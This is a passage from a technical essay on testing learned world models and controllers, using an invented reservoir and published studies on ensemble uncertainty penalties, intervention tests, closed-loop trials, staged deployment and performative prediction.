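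If the members share their mistake about plan X, the engineers may get a u of 0.5 instead of 3. X's penalised score is then 9.5, the controller chooses it, and the supposed lower limit is 2.5 points above the true benefit. The optimiser favours such plans because it now searches for high predicted reward together with low u. The penalty only deters it from plans on which the members disagree, so it can still exploit errors they share.

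In their experiments, Yu and colleagues set u to the largest standard deviation that any member predicts for the next state. This is a member's own estimate of noise, not the disagreement between members. They state that it "lacks theoretical guarantees" but find it accurate enough to perform well. They also tune λ by hand. With the total variation distance and a discount factor of 0.99, the theoretical value of λ is 99 times the largest single-step reward. An error of 0.01 at every step would then subtract 99 such rewards from a possible return of 100.

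MOPO's average score beat that of the unpenalised method it builds on for 11 of 12 benchmark datasets. On the other dataset, MOPO scored 23.7 and the unpenalised method scored 56.0. These results show that the penalty often leads to better policies, but not that u bounds the error.

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use a cut-off instead of a gradual penalty. They count a state and action as known only if they can guarantee that the model's total variation error there is at most α. Any other combination sends the modelled episode to a state called HALT, where it stays and earns a large negative reward. Apart from errors in the starting state, their theorem gives

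real return ≥ return in the pessimistic model − 2γ R_max α/(1 − γ)²

With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and an α of 0.001, the allowance for error is 19.8 times the largest reward, R_max.

The practical version replaces the guarantee with a test of agreement. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a combination as unknown if the members' predictions differ by more than a threshold. Five copies of model B would make identical predictions and pass this test, so the modelled episode would continue with a water level 0.40 m too high.

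*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes a method, related to MOReL, that cuts off modelled episodes when the variance among five predictions passes a fixed threshold. According to the paper, this variance should fall as the model becomes more accurate, which would allow longer episodes. In the confounded reservoir, however, more data would reduce the variance and lengthen the episodes without improving the predicted effect of a release.

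### Spread and error under an optimised policy

The direct test is to let a policy exploit the model and then compare spread with error in the states the policy reaches. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) did this on two simulated robots in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies inside learned models with no penalty and picked those whose returns the models overestimated most. They then loaded each modelled state and action into the true simulator and compared the model's predicted next state with the simulator's. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the squared error, first on data from other policies and then on the exploiting policies.

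| Measure | HalfCheetah: other policies → exploiting policies | Hopper: other policies → exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.82 → 0.61 | 0.79 → 0.79 |
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 → 0.58 | 0.71 → 0.73 |
| Largest difference between members (MOReL) | 0.79 → 0.58 | 0.77 → 0.75 |

On HalfCheetah, all three measures tracked model error clearly less well once a policy had exploited the model, while on Hopper they hardly changed. A check on another policy's data would have been almost equally reassuring in both cases. Even with a correlation of 0.79, some states can have low spread and large error, and an optimiser needs only a few such states to exploit the model.

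Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, tested whether penalising ensemble spread makes a planner safer. A simulated robot had to reach a goal among fixed and moving obstacles, and at each step the planner compared 50 action sequences. Without a penalty, the robot collided in 26% of 200 episodes. The collision rate was 30% with a moderate penalty on spread and 34% with a stronger one. The correlation between spread and closeness to a collision was below 0.15. When the planner instead penalised predicted closeness to obstacles, the collision rate fell to as little as 1%.

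The rise from 26% to 34% is less than two standard errors if we treat the episodes as independent samples, so the evidence that the penalty failed to help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. The planner's cost function also had no other term for collisions. The result shows that spread can't replace a measure of danger, but it doesn't show that a spread penalty is useless alongside one. Wang limits the finding to settings where the robot sees only part of the situation and costs change abruptly, and says that such penalties give more sensible results elsewhere. Spread and danger also differ in the reservoir case, where all ensemble members may correctly agree that a plan will cause a flood.

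### What high and low spread show

High spread is evidence that the model is unreliable for the plan being evaluated. If two members predict levels of 34.8 and 35.2 m for the same day, at least one must be off by 0.2 m or more. The ensemble's average may still be right, and the plan may be harmless. The engineers can respond by forbidding the plan, shortening the forecast or collecting data on that combination of level and release.

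Low spread shows only that the record and the training method led every ensemble member to the same answer. It is evidence of a small error if the record contains the operators' reasons for acting and cases like the one in question, if spread matched the actual error at that lead time in earlier checks, and if the ensemble didn't help to choose the plan. Otherwise, the engineers can use spread to shorten a horizon but not to extend one. A spread that passes 0.30 m on day four is a reason to trust that plan's forecast for only three days, but five members that still agree on day ten may all be making the same mistake.

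## Testing the model by intervening

The model can be wrong about a release nobody has tried, even when ensemble spread is low. To find out, someone has to set that release and compare the result with the prediction. Such a test can give an interventional horizon, which is a prediction horizon measured while the tester, or the policy under test, chooses the actions. This horizon applies only to the plans or policy tested.

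The engineers can run four kinds of test, each more expensive than the one before. They can branch a simulation from one starting state, test the model outside its usual conditions, let the controller operate a simulated or real reservoir for a trial period, and put the controller into service in stages.

### Branches from one starting state

In a branch test, the engineers put a simulator into a chosen state, run it forward under several release plans and have the model predict each outcome. Everything except the plan is the same in each branch, so any difference between the outcomes is caused by the plan. An unrecorded telephone warning can't confound the comparison, because the engineers choose the releases themselves.

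Model B predicts that the level falls by a fifth of its excess above target every day, whatever the release. The table shows the model's error in metres when the reservoir starts 1.0 m above target and no rain falls. The tolerance is 0.30 m.

| Plan | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release a fifth of the excess daily, as the operators did | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No limit |
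| Release a tenth of the excess daily | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.25 | No limit (error peaks at 0.27) |
| Keep the gates shut | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 1 day |
| Release 0.6 m on day 1, then nothing | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0 days |

The same model has an unlimited horizon for two plans and almost none for the other two. An average over the four would hide this difference, so the engineers should report a horizon for each type of plan, or the shortest horizon among the plans the controller may choose. The last row shows why the error must stay within the tolerance at every earlier moment. By day four the prediction is almost exact, but only because the model's level has drifted down to the true one.

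When rain matters, the branches should use the same simulated rain. If the level on day six has standard deviation σ under each plan, and the levels under two plans have correlation ρ, their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). If σ is 0.40 m and each branch has separate rain, ρ is 0, and the engineers need about 356 pairs of runs to measure the effect of a plan with a standard error of 0.03 m. If shared rain raises ρ to 0.95, they need 18 pairs.

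Gao and colleagues used branches to measure how much an agent loses by relying on predicted consequences instead of real ones. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the agent proposed four actions at each step. The researchers tried each distinct action for one step in a copy of the environment, and a second network, the critic, estimated the chance of completing the task from each resulting state. The agent then took the action with the highest estimate. It completed 70.4% of the tasks this way, compared with 56.9% when it took the most common of its four proposals. When the critic instead rated states predicted by the world model, the agent completed 66.4%.

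The predictions therefore kept 9.5 of the 13.5 percentage points gained with real branches. Gao and colleagues traced part of the loss to newly revealed objects, which the model predicts badly. When they deleted these objects from the real observations, success fell to 59.1%, so much of the benefit of seeing an action's real outcome came from what the action revealed.

The size of a predicted difference also affects how reliable it is. The researchers played on from pairs of branches to estimate which action more often led to success. Of the 195 pairs with different estimates, the critic ranked 57% correctly, even though it was given the real next states. In the quarter of pairs where its two values differed most, it ranked 71% correctly. Engineers who use a model to compare release plans can run the same check to find how large a predicted advantage has to be before they trust it.

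A branch test requires a state that the tester can restore. Gao and colleagues could restore any step of an episode by replaying its actions, because their environments are deterministic. Testers cannot restore a real reservoir to an earlier state, so branch tests of the controller need a simulator, and their results depend on how well the simulator represents the dam.

### Imposed perturbations

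In a perturbation test, the tester changes part of the model's state or inputs, runs the model forward, and subtracts the results of a run without the change. The change doesn't have to be an action that any agent could take. It can also be large, whereas the fluctuation-response theorem in general covers only small changes.

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, perturbed Pangu-Weather, a neural network that learned to forecast global weather from data for 1979 to 2017. They started from an average winter or summer atmosphere. The network would normally change this average state, so they calculated the change over one step and subtracted it at every step. The atmosphere then stayed still unless they disturbed it. They tried four disturbances:

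- They warmed the air over part of the tropics by 0.1 K a day. Over 20 days, waves spread into both hemispheres in a pattern similar to the one known from theory.
- They placed a trough of low pressure at the western end of the North Pacific storm track. Realistic storms and fronts developed from it.
- They lowered the height of one pressure surface without changing the wind. Air began to flow towards the low, then turned with the Earth's rotation until it blew nearly along the height contours after six hours.
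- They placed a low-pressure system in the subtropical Atlantic. If it was weaker than about 5 hPa, it didn't intensify, but stronger systems quickly did. A strong system decayed when they removed all the water vapour.

The effects of each local disturbance spread at realistic speeds, although Hakim and Masanam had expected an immediate response around the world because nothing in the training prevented it. This is good evidence that the network had learned more than which weather maps tend to follow each other. But the researchers judged the responses against theory and earlier studies, without running the same experiments in a physics-based model. The tests therefore don't measure the error in metres or degrees, and a prediction horizon can't be calculated from them.

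Three years later, *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) reported less reassuring results from a larger comparison of eight AI climate models from six groups. Each model received the observed sea surface temperatures and simulated the atmosphere from late 1978 to 2024. Seven were trained only on data up to 2014, which left 2015–2024 as a test period. The eighth, DLESyM, was also trained on later data, up to June 2016.

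Most of the AI models had smaller average errors on the historical record than GFDL-CM4, a physics-based climate model. This comparison favours the AI models, because they were trained on the same reconstruction of past weather used as the reference, and because the GFDL-CM4 run ended in 2014. Most of the AI models also had larger errors in the test period than in the training period.

Henn and colleagues then raised the sea surface temperature everywhere by 2 K and by 4 K. Nobody knows the exact response, but physics-based models agree that the air over the sea should warm about as much as the water, and the air over land should warm more. Three of the AI models predicted cooling over land and too little warming of the air over the sea.

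One possible cause is how the models handle land cells. A network that takes a global map of sea surface temperatures needs a number in these cells too. Several groups filled them with a constant and left it unchanged when they warmed the sea. The network then received much warmer seas beside unchanged land values, a pattern absent from its training data.

| Model | Land cells in the sea temperature input | Raised with the sea? | Response over land |
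|---|---|---|---|
| cBottle-1.3 | Constant 290 K | No | Cooling |
| MD-1.5 | Constant average, with a map of the missing cells | No | Cooling |
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | No fill; the model's own land temperatures | Not applicable | Cooling |
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | Long-term average | No | Warming, but no stronger than over the sea |
| DLESyM | Interpolated from the nearby sea | Yes | Stronger warming than over the sea |
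| NeuralGCM-HRD | No fill; learned values for land and ice | Not applicable | Stronger warming than over the sea |

(The eighth model, NeuralGCM, is a coarser version of NeuralGCM-HRD.)

The table only partly supports the explanation. Two of the three models that cooled had fixed fill values, but ACE2.1-ERA5 cooled without any. The two ArchesWeather models had fixed fill values and still warmed. Henn and colleagues conclude that other factors must play a role, such as a network's sensitivity to changes over large areas. A clearer experiment would be to use interpolated land values to retrain one of the models that cooled, and then warm the sea again. Raising the constant during the test wouldn't settle the question, because a network trained only with 290 K over land has never been trained on 294 K there.

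The reservoir engineers could make a similar mistake by doubling the inflow in a test but leaving the upstream gauge at its old reading. The model would then receive contradictory inputs, and a bad response might come from the contradiction rather than the larger inflow. The engineers need to list the inputs that would change together in reality and decide whether to change each one.

In the historical test, the three models that cooled over land also followed the warming of 2015–2024 less accurately than the others, which was a possible sign of the problem. With so few models this could be a coincidence, and an engineer who looked only at average errors would have missed it. Henn and colleagues suspect that the project's rules partly caused this in ACE2.1-ERA5. A similar version that received the carbon dioxide concentration had followed the trend, but the project withheld this input because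 a network can use a steadily rising number to tell the date and learn when individual events happened.

Observational records in general have this weakness. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, point out that history contains only one slow response to human influence, during which greenhouse gases, aerosols and other influences changed together. They therefore want climate models to take each influence as a separate input, so that testers can change one at a time. They call good performance on the historical record necessary but insufficient.

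### A perturbation test with a known answer

A tester needs to know the correct response to measure the error in a model's response. In *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, Subel and Zanna (2026) trained neural networks to imitate the ocean in a numerical climate model under pre-industrial conditions. They then drove the networks with surface winds and heat from the same climate model's simulation of 6,000 years ago, when Earth's orbit was different and sunlight had a different seasonal pattern. The climate model had also simulated the ocean of that period, which provided the correct response.

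In every region, at most 0.01% of the temperatures and salinities in the new conditions lay outside the range of the training data. The test therefore mainly measured how well the networks handled new patterns of familiar values, as the variants in *AnyGoal* do.

The networks reproduced the spatial pattern of the response better than its size. For the change in the seasonal temperature range of the upper Pacific, the pre-industrial network's map had a correlation of 0.87 with the correct one, but its variations were only 0.66 times as large. When Subel and Zanna ran two networks, each in the climate it had learned from, the difference between them had a correlation of 0.99 with the correct change and a relative size of 1.03. The shortfall therefore appeared only when a network ran in a climate it had not learned from. Between 200 and 1,000 m down, the pre-industrial network's long-term response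 was almost uncorrelated with the correct one (0.01).

They also compared the pre-industrial network with a control that received only the surface winds and heat, not the state of the ocean. This control reached a correlation of only 0.27 for the seasonal change, so the full network must have learned something about how the ocean evolves. But for the long-term response in the tropical Pacific, the control scored 0.77 and the full network 0.64, so a good match there doesn't show that a model has learned any ocean dynamics. At the reservoir, a control that predicts the level from rainfall alone could serve the same purpose.

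The networks with the best ordinary test scores were not reliably the ones that responded best. Subel and Zanna compared checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at different points in its training. Across four training runs, the rank correlation between test error and the quality of the response ranged from about +0.1 to +0.9 in the Pacific and from −0.5 to +0.7 in the Atlantic. A positive value means that checkpoints with larger test errors responded better. Ensemble spread did not track the quality of the response either. The researchers chose an early checkpoint for the pre-industrial network after seeing that its responses got worse late in training, so their figures describe the network before that decline.

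When the true response is known, engineers can find a model's horizon by tracking its error in the response over time. Suppose a reservoir model reproduces two-thirds of every true response. Its error stays within a tolerance of 0.30 m as long as the true response is no larger than 0.90 m. If an extra release lowers the level by 0.20 m a day, the horizon is four days, and if it lowers the level by 0.40 m a day, the horizon is two days. A perturbation test at one size therefore can't give a horizon for all sizes, even when the model's relative error is constant.

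### Closed-loop trials

A tester chooses what to change in branches and perturbations, but in a closed-loop test the controller chooses its actions using the model's predictions. The closed-loop result therefore also reflects the controller's tendency to find plans that the model overrates.

Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, ran such tests in LunarLander, a simulation in which a craft has to land softly on a pad. They trained a world model on 872 episodes flown by two human pilots and saved 100 checkpoints, one every five epochs (passes through the data). A planner then flew 20 episodes with each checkpoint. At every step, it tested 25-step action sequences on the model and carried out the first action of the best sequence.

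In one training run, the average return over seven neighbouring checkpoints rose to +153.0 around epoch 310 and collapsed after epoch 380. On the paper's scale, a return above +200 is perfect and one below −100 is catastrophic. The validation loss, which measures the model's error on held-out human episodes, kept improving during the collapse. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would therefore have meant choosing a model with which the planner flew badly.

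Repeating the training could change the outcome. With the same data, settings and random seed, a run on one type of graphics processor averaged −31.9 over its last ten checkpoints, while a run on another averaged +157.6. Five of eight runs with different seeds collapsed.

Smolyanskiy and Shock looked for a warning sign they could measure without flying. They calculated 27 offline measures and summarised each in four ways, which gave 108 candidates to compare across 17 training runs. With so many candidates, one is likely to match the outcomes by luck. They therefore used a permutation test, which shuffles the outcomes among the runs and records the best match any candidate achieves by chance. None of the 108 matched the real outcomes better than this. The most promising one had an absolute rank correlation of 0.82 with the outcome, but on 12 new runs its absolute correlations were only 0.17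 and 0.09.

The paper's earlier versions were about one of these measures, which estimates how much of what the model uses to predict reward could show up in the next observations. In the original run, the measure had a correlation of −0.71 with the return, and Smolyanskiy and Shock claimed that it could select good checkpoints offline. Across further runs, the correlation ranged from −0.71 to +0.79, and they withdrew the claim.

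The study doesn't rule out that some offline measure could work. Seventeen runs are too few to detect a weak predictor, and none of the eight runs collapsed in a second task, which involved moving a simulated arm to a target. But engineers who have only the record can't tell which task theirs resembles. Smolyanskiy and Shock recommend setting aside a small budget for closed-loop tests.

In their experiments, returns varied between episodes with a standard deviation of about 80 to 120, so an average over 20 episodes has a standard error of about 18 to 27. Twenty episodes are therefore enough to detect a drop of 130 points or more, but not to choose between neighbouring checkpoints. Picking the policy with the highest score also overstates how well it performs. One policy, picked as the best of 20, averaged +217.5 on the episodes used to pick it and +189.5 on 100 new ones. Engineers should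 choose a controller on one set of trials and measure its performance on another.

A return shows whether the controller and the model work together, but it doesn't measure a prediction horizon. To measure a horizon at the reservoir, the engineers have to save each morning's forecast and compare it with the levels that follow. This is difficult because the controller makes a new plan every morning, so by day three it may no longer be following the plan that the first forecast assumed.

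The engineers could rerun the forecast with the controller's actual releases, but the controller chose those releases in response to rain that fell after the forecast began. A large release on day three is a clue that it rained on day two, so the model would receive information it couldn't have when making a real forecast. A better method is to choose some mornings at random and let the controller carry out its whole plan without revising it, unless the operators see a danger and stop the plan.

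Suppose that in a trial with 50 such plans, the error is 0.07 m on day one and grows by a factor of 1.6 a day, to 0.11, 0.18, 0.29 and 0.46 m on days two to five. The horizon appears to be four days instead of the six measured on the operators' record. But if the errors are independent and normal, the typical error estimated from 50 plans has a standard error of about 10%. The upper 95% limit on the error is then 0.21 m for day three and 0.33 m for day four, which is over the tolerance. The trial therefore supports a horizon of three days, and the engineers would need about 630 plans to support four.

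These plans test the model under fixed releases. If the engineers want to make claims about the controller's ordinary behaviour, including its daily changes of plan, they should simulate the model and the controller together, starting from the actual conditions each morning. They can then check whether the real levels fall within the predicted range as often as they should.

### Staged deployment and re-measurement

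Because a trial covers only one policy, the engineers should introduce the controller in stages and measure the horizon again at each one. For the invented reservoir, the stages might be:

1. The controller proposes releases and the operators decide. This shows how often the controller would leave the record, but not what its releases would do.
2. The controller operates the gates, but only with combinations of level and release that the log covers well.
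3. The engineers allow one new combination at a time, such as large releases at middle levels, and keep the others forbidden.

At each stage, the controller should plan only as far ahead as the horizon measured so far. The engineers should move to the next stage only if the upper limit on the error, not just the average, is within the tolerance. They should also record every time an operator overrides the controller. Operators will step in when things look worst, so dropping those days from the analysis will make the model look better than it is.

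Some changes that count as a new policy may look minor, such as a change in how actions are chosen from a network's outputs. Smolyanskiy and Shock also trained a network to imitate the pilots without a world model. Over 20 episodes, it averaged +185.6 when it drew its actions at random from its predicted probabilities, and the same network averaged −190.2 when it always took the most probable action. The pilots had switched the main engine on and off, and the network had learned how often they fired it. Always taking the most probable action turned a firing probability such as 0.55 into continuous firing.

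Retraining the world model, even on the same data, is another reason to measure again, because one of two nominally identical LunarLander runs collapsed. Wider gate limits, a new objective or a longer search for plans can change which of the model's errors the controller exploits.

The method of Gao and colleagues builds re-measurement into training. In each round, the agent replays some episodes up to a random step, tries a different action there and plays on to the end. Each pair of outcomes shows whether the action that the world model and critic preferred really did better. The researchers sort the pairs into three groups by the size of the predicted difference and give each group a weight:

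weight = n/(n + 40) × g/0.05, kept between 0 and 1

Here n is the number of pairs in the group, and g is the average gain from following the preference, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. For example, if a group has 60 pairs and the preferred action did better in three more of them than it did worse, g is 0.05 and the weight is 0.6. A group with fewer than 20 pairs gets a weight of zero, and the calculation uses only pairs from the previous four rounds.

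These weights control how much the agent learns from a prediction and don't guarantee safety. But the engineers could apply the same two rules to a horizon. A measurement would expire after a set number of policy changes, and a new policy would have no horizon of its own until it had enough trials. If a change is small enough that they can limit the density ratio between the old and new policies, the earlier measurement still gives a bound, though a looser one.

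Staged deployment measures typical errors better than it measures rare disasters. If no flood occurs in n independent periods, the 95% upper limit on the chance of a flood in one period is about 3/n. To support a claim that this chance is below 1% in any ten days, the engineers would need about 300 ten-day periods without a flood, which is more than eight years under an unchanged policy. So they will have to estimate small probabilities with a model or simulator, and use the deployment data to check the parts they can observe.

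### When the test itself is dangerous

A serious objection to testing by intervention is that the releases the engineers most need to understand may be too dangerous to try. A large release could flood people downstream, and keeping the gates shut before a storm could let water overtop the dam. Each of the usual replies answers only part of this objection.

The engineers can simulate a flood thousands of times without harming anyone, but they then have to ask whether the simulator is right about floods. Beucler and colleagues point out that testing an AI climate model against a physics-based simulation shows how faithfully it reproduces that simulation, not how well it describes the Earth. Physics-based models also disagree about how much the planet would warm, and nobody can check them against a climate that hasn't occurred. Similarly, if the reservoir simulator leaves out the flow over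 the spillway, a learned model can match it perfectly and still be wrong in a flood.

The engineers can limit this risk by comparing the simulator with the real dam wherever they have data, and using a second simulator with different assumptions. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence if both rely on the same survey of the reservoir bed. A simulator is more useful for rejecting a model than for approving one. If the model fails in a simulator that reproduces ordinary days well, the engineers have found a problem without risking anything.

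The engineers can also make small changes to the real releases on days when there is plenty of room for error. They can't recover the released water, but the river soon replaces a small amount. Suppose that on randomly chosen mornings they release enough extra water to lower the level by 5 cm. If day-one levels vary around the forecast with a standard deviation of 5 cm, they need about 50 mornings with the extra release and 50 without it to measure the effect with a standard error of 1 cm. This would be precise enough to show that model B, which predicts no effect, is wrong.

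A small change can't reveal a threshold that it doesn't reach. In the Pangu-Weather experiments, a tester who tried only disturbances weaker than 5 hPa would have concluded that low-pressure systems in the subtropical Atlantic fade away, although stronger disturbances became hurricanes. At the reservoir, the top of the spillway is such a threshold. The engineers can extend a result from small releases to large ones only if they know enough about the physics to rule out a threshold in between.

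Natural experiments, in which something unrelated to the water sets the release, can supply larger changes. A gate might jam, or repairs to a bridge downstream might force the operators to hold water back for a week. The engineers can give the model the conditions before the event and the releases that followed, then compare its forecast with the recorded levels. But if gates jam because storms cut the power, the jams coincide with high inflow, and the event is confounded in the same way as the operators' ordinary choices. Such events are also rare, and a single one can show that a model is wrong but can't establish a reliable horizon.

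For some actions, such as a very large release from a low reservoir before a storm, the engineers may have no natural experiment, no safe small version and no simulator they trust. They then have no measured horizon for the action and should forbid it. If they leave it permitted but untested, the controller may carry out the dangerous experiment during a real storm, when the operators have had no chance to prepare.

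## Finding out whether a forecast changes what it forecasts

In the tests so far, someone changed the water level by moving the gates. If the engineers publish forecasts for the invented reservoir, the level can change even if no one moves the gates, because farmers may read the forecast and pump water early. A forecast that changes the outcome it predicts is called reflexive, or performative in machine learning. A closed-loop trial with secret forecasts doesn't include this effect, so a horizon measured in one may not hold once the forecasts are public.

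### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

A self-fulfilling forecast moves the outcome towards the forecast, and a self-defeating one moves it away. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges the customer more interest, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the opposite effect, in which drivers leaving a concert all take the route with the shortest time predicted by a navigation system and so fill it with traffic.

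Reactions like these can make a model look better or worse than it is. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two kinds of hospital model. One predicts which patients will soon return to hospital, so that staff can prevent it. The other predicts which patients will die, and doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment because of that prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of returning. Nurses visit them all and only 20 return, so the model seems to have overestimated the risk twofold. The second model gives 100 patients a 90% risk of dying, although only 60 would die with full treatment. Doctors withdraw treatment and 92 die, so the model seems accurate.

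The direction of the effect depends partly on how people respond to each other. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. The reservoir's forecasts may reach both kinds. A farmer who pumps early because the neighbours will is a tracker, while a resident who puts off watering the garden because everyone else will be watering is a hermit. If their reactions cancel out this year, they may not next year, when more farmers read the forecast.

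### Reactions to a policy rule

People also react to how they expect a decision-maker to behave, even if nobody publishes a forecast. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made this point against the statistical models that economists used to compare government policies. Those models rely on relationships in past data, which depend on decisions people made under past policies. When the policy changes, people decide differently and the relationships change too. The usual example is the Phillips curve, which showed lower unemployment in times of higher inflation. Governments could not count on higher inflation to lower unemployment, because firms and workers would come to expect the inflation and adjust to it.

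Suppose the reservoir's operators always released extra water in dry spells, so farmers downstream never built ponds. The controller saves this water for later. After two dry summers the farmers build ponds and fill them every spring, so the river below the dam runs lower in spring even when the controller releases what the operators would have released. The engineers could have adjusted for every recorded cause and still mispredicted the spring flow, because the log covers only the period when farmers trusted the operators to release extra water.

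The engineers need different tests for the two kinds of reaction. They can remove the reaction to a forecast by not publishing it, but that doesn't remove the ponds, which are a reaction to the controller's rule. To measure that second reaction, they have to compare places or periods with different rules and wait until people have learned what the rule is.

### Whether a correct public forecast can exist

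A forecaster can try to allow for people's reaction to a forecast, but people will then react to the corrected forecast, which may need another correction. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) reports that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a prediction can make it false. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) replied with a proof that a correct public forecast can exist, and Herbert Simon published a similar proof about election forecasts in the same year.

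An invented example shows how the proof works. A town draws 10 megalitres (ML, or millions of litres) a day from the reservoir when nobody publishes a forecast of demand. When the engineers publish a forecast F, residents save water, and demand becomes

demand = 10 − b × F

where b is the strength of the reaction. Let b be 0.5. A forecast of 10 ML then leads to a demand of 5 ML, and a forecast of 5 ML leads to a demand of 7.5 ML, so both are wrong.

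A graph can show the published forecast on the horizontal axis and the demand that follows on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 10. Demand equals the forecast at every point on the diagonal. The line for the town's reaction starts at a height of 10 on the left edge, above the diagonal, and ends at a height of 5 on the right edge, below it. Because the line is unbroken, it must cross the diagonal, and it does so where F = 10 − 0.5F, at about 6.67 ML. If the engineers publish 6.67, demand will be 6.67. This is the fixed-point forecast, which is correct after people have reacted to it.

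The reaction can also be a curve. If every possible outcome lies between 0 and 10, the curve can't start below the diagonal or end above it, so a curve without breaks must meet the diagonal somewhere. For forecasts of several quantities, Grunberg and Modigliani, like Simon, relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this result to more dimensions.

The proof shows that a self-defeating reaction doesn't by itself rule out a correct forecast, but it doesn't give the forecaster a practical way to find one. As Palacio-Vera points out, the forecaster would have to know the whole reaction, including how far people will believe the forecast.

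### What happens when engineers keep updating the forecast

Engineers who don't know b might publish the latest demand as the next forecast. They start with a model trained on records from before they published forecasts, when demand was always 10 ML. The model has no error on held-out days at any lead time, so its passive horizon is unlimited. When they publish its first forecast of 10 ML, demand falls to 5 ML, so the forecast is 5 ML too high.

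| Publication | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast with b = 0.5 (ML) | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 6.25 |
| Demand that follows (ML) | 5 | 7.5 | 6.25 | 6.88 |
| Forecast with b = 1.2 (ML) | 5 | 4 | 5.2 | 3.76 |
| Demand that follows (ML) | 4 | 5.2 | 3.76 | 5.49 |

With b = 0.5, the error halves with each update and the forecasts approach 6.67 ML. With b = 1.2, a correct forecast still exists, at about 4.55 ML, but updating moves the forecasts away from it. The forecasts in the table start close to it, at 5 ML, and each error is 1.2 times the one before. If the engineers start by forecasting 10 ML instead, demand drops to zero. They then forecast zero, demand returns to 10 ML, and the forecasts keep alternating between the two.

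The reaction can also shorten the horizon, because people have more time to change their plans when a forecast looks further ahead. Suppose b is 0.05 for a forecast of tomorrow's demand, 0.1 for two days ahead and 0.3 for three. The model from before publication always forecasts 10 ML, so it misses by 0.5, 1 and 3 ML. With a tolerance of 1 ML, its horizon on first publication is two days. The error grows with lead time only because residents have longer to react.

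Palacio-Vera describes a related 1964 result by the economist Kurt Rothschild, for farm products whose growers decide how much to produce from the price they expect. The price swung less and less until it settled when the public price forecast was exactly right, but it never reached its equilibrium when the forecast was imperfect and growers believed it even partly.

### No correct forecast, or several

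The fixed-point proof fails if the reaction has a jump. Suppose the town bans garden watering whenever the forecast is 7 ML or more, and demand is 4 ML with the ban and 10 ML without it. Every forecast below 7 ML leads to demand of 10 ML, and every other forecast leads to 4 ML, so no forecast is correct. On the graph, the reaction jumps across the diagonal without touching it. Rules like this are common. Perdomo mentions school counsellors who often give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed threshold.

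Economists have also disagreed about how often a correct forecast exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argued that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases of self-defeating forecasts. Both can be right, because Jordan's result shows that a correct prediction can fail to exist, not that this is typical. Neither result helps the engineers unless they know how their own town's reaction varies with the forecast.

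If depositors withdraw their money whenever they expect others to, a forecast of a bank run or of calm is self-fulfilling as long as they believe it. Palacio-Vera concludes that when everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even if the forecaster couldn't have made a correct private one. A good record of public forecasts is then weak evidence that the forecaster understands the bank.

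### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues extended this reasoning from single forecasts to machine-learning models. They write θ for the parameters of a model and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when someone puts that model to use. They compare D(θ) to the result of an intervention that sets θ, so it answers an interventional question about the model itself. The performative risk of a model is its average loss, or error score, on the data that its own use produces:

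PR(θ) = average of loss(data; θ), with data drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that this one produces, so retraining on that data gives the same model again. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that it produces itself.

The two can differ, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin. In an example with two equally common kinds of day, the model gives an event a probability of 0.5 + θ on the first kind and 0.5 − θ on the second. The event's true probability is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2θ on the first kind and 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2θ on the second, so a more confident forecast makes the outcome more predictable. The two values of 0.2 are invented. The table gives the results for the first kind of day, and those for the second mirror them.

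| Model | θ | Forecast | True probability after the forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best before any reaction | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable model gives the correct probability. The optimal model exaggerates it by almost seven percentage points but has a smaller average error, because the exaggeration pushes the event's actual probability further from 50%. If the event were a flood, nobody would want a model that reduced its error by making floods more likely. In the water demand example, the stable model is also optimal because the fixed-point forecast has no error.

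Kehrenberg and colleagues note that stability is also easier to check than optimality. Engineers only have to deploy a model, retrain on the resulting data and see whether the model changes. To show that a model is optimal, they would have to know what data every other model would produce.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if

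ε < γ/β

The three constants describe the reaction and the loss:

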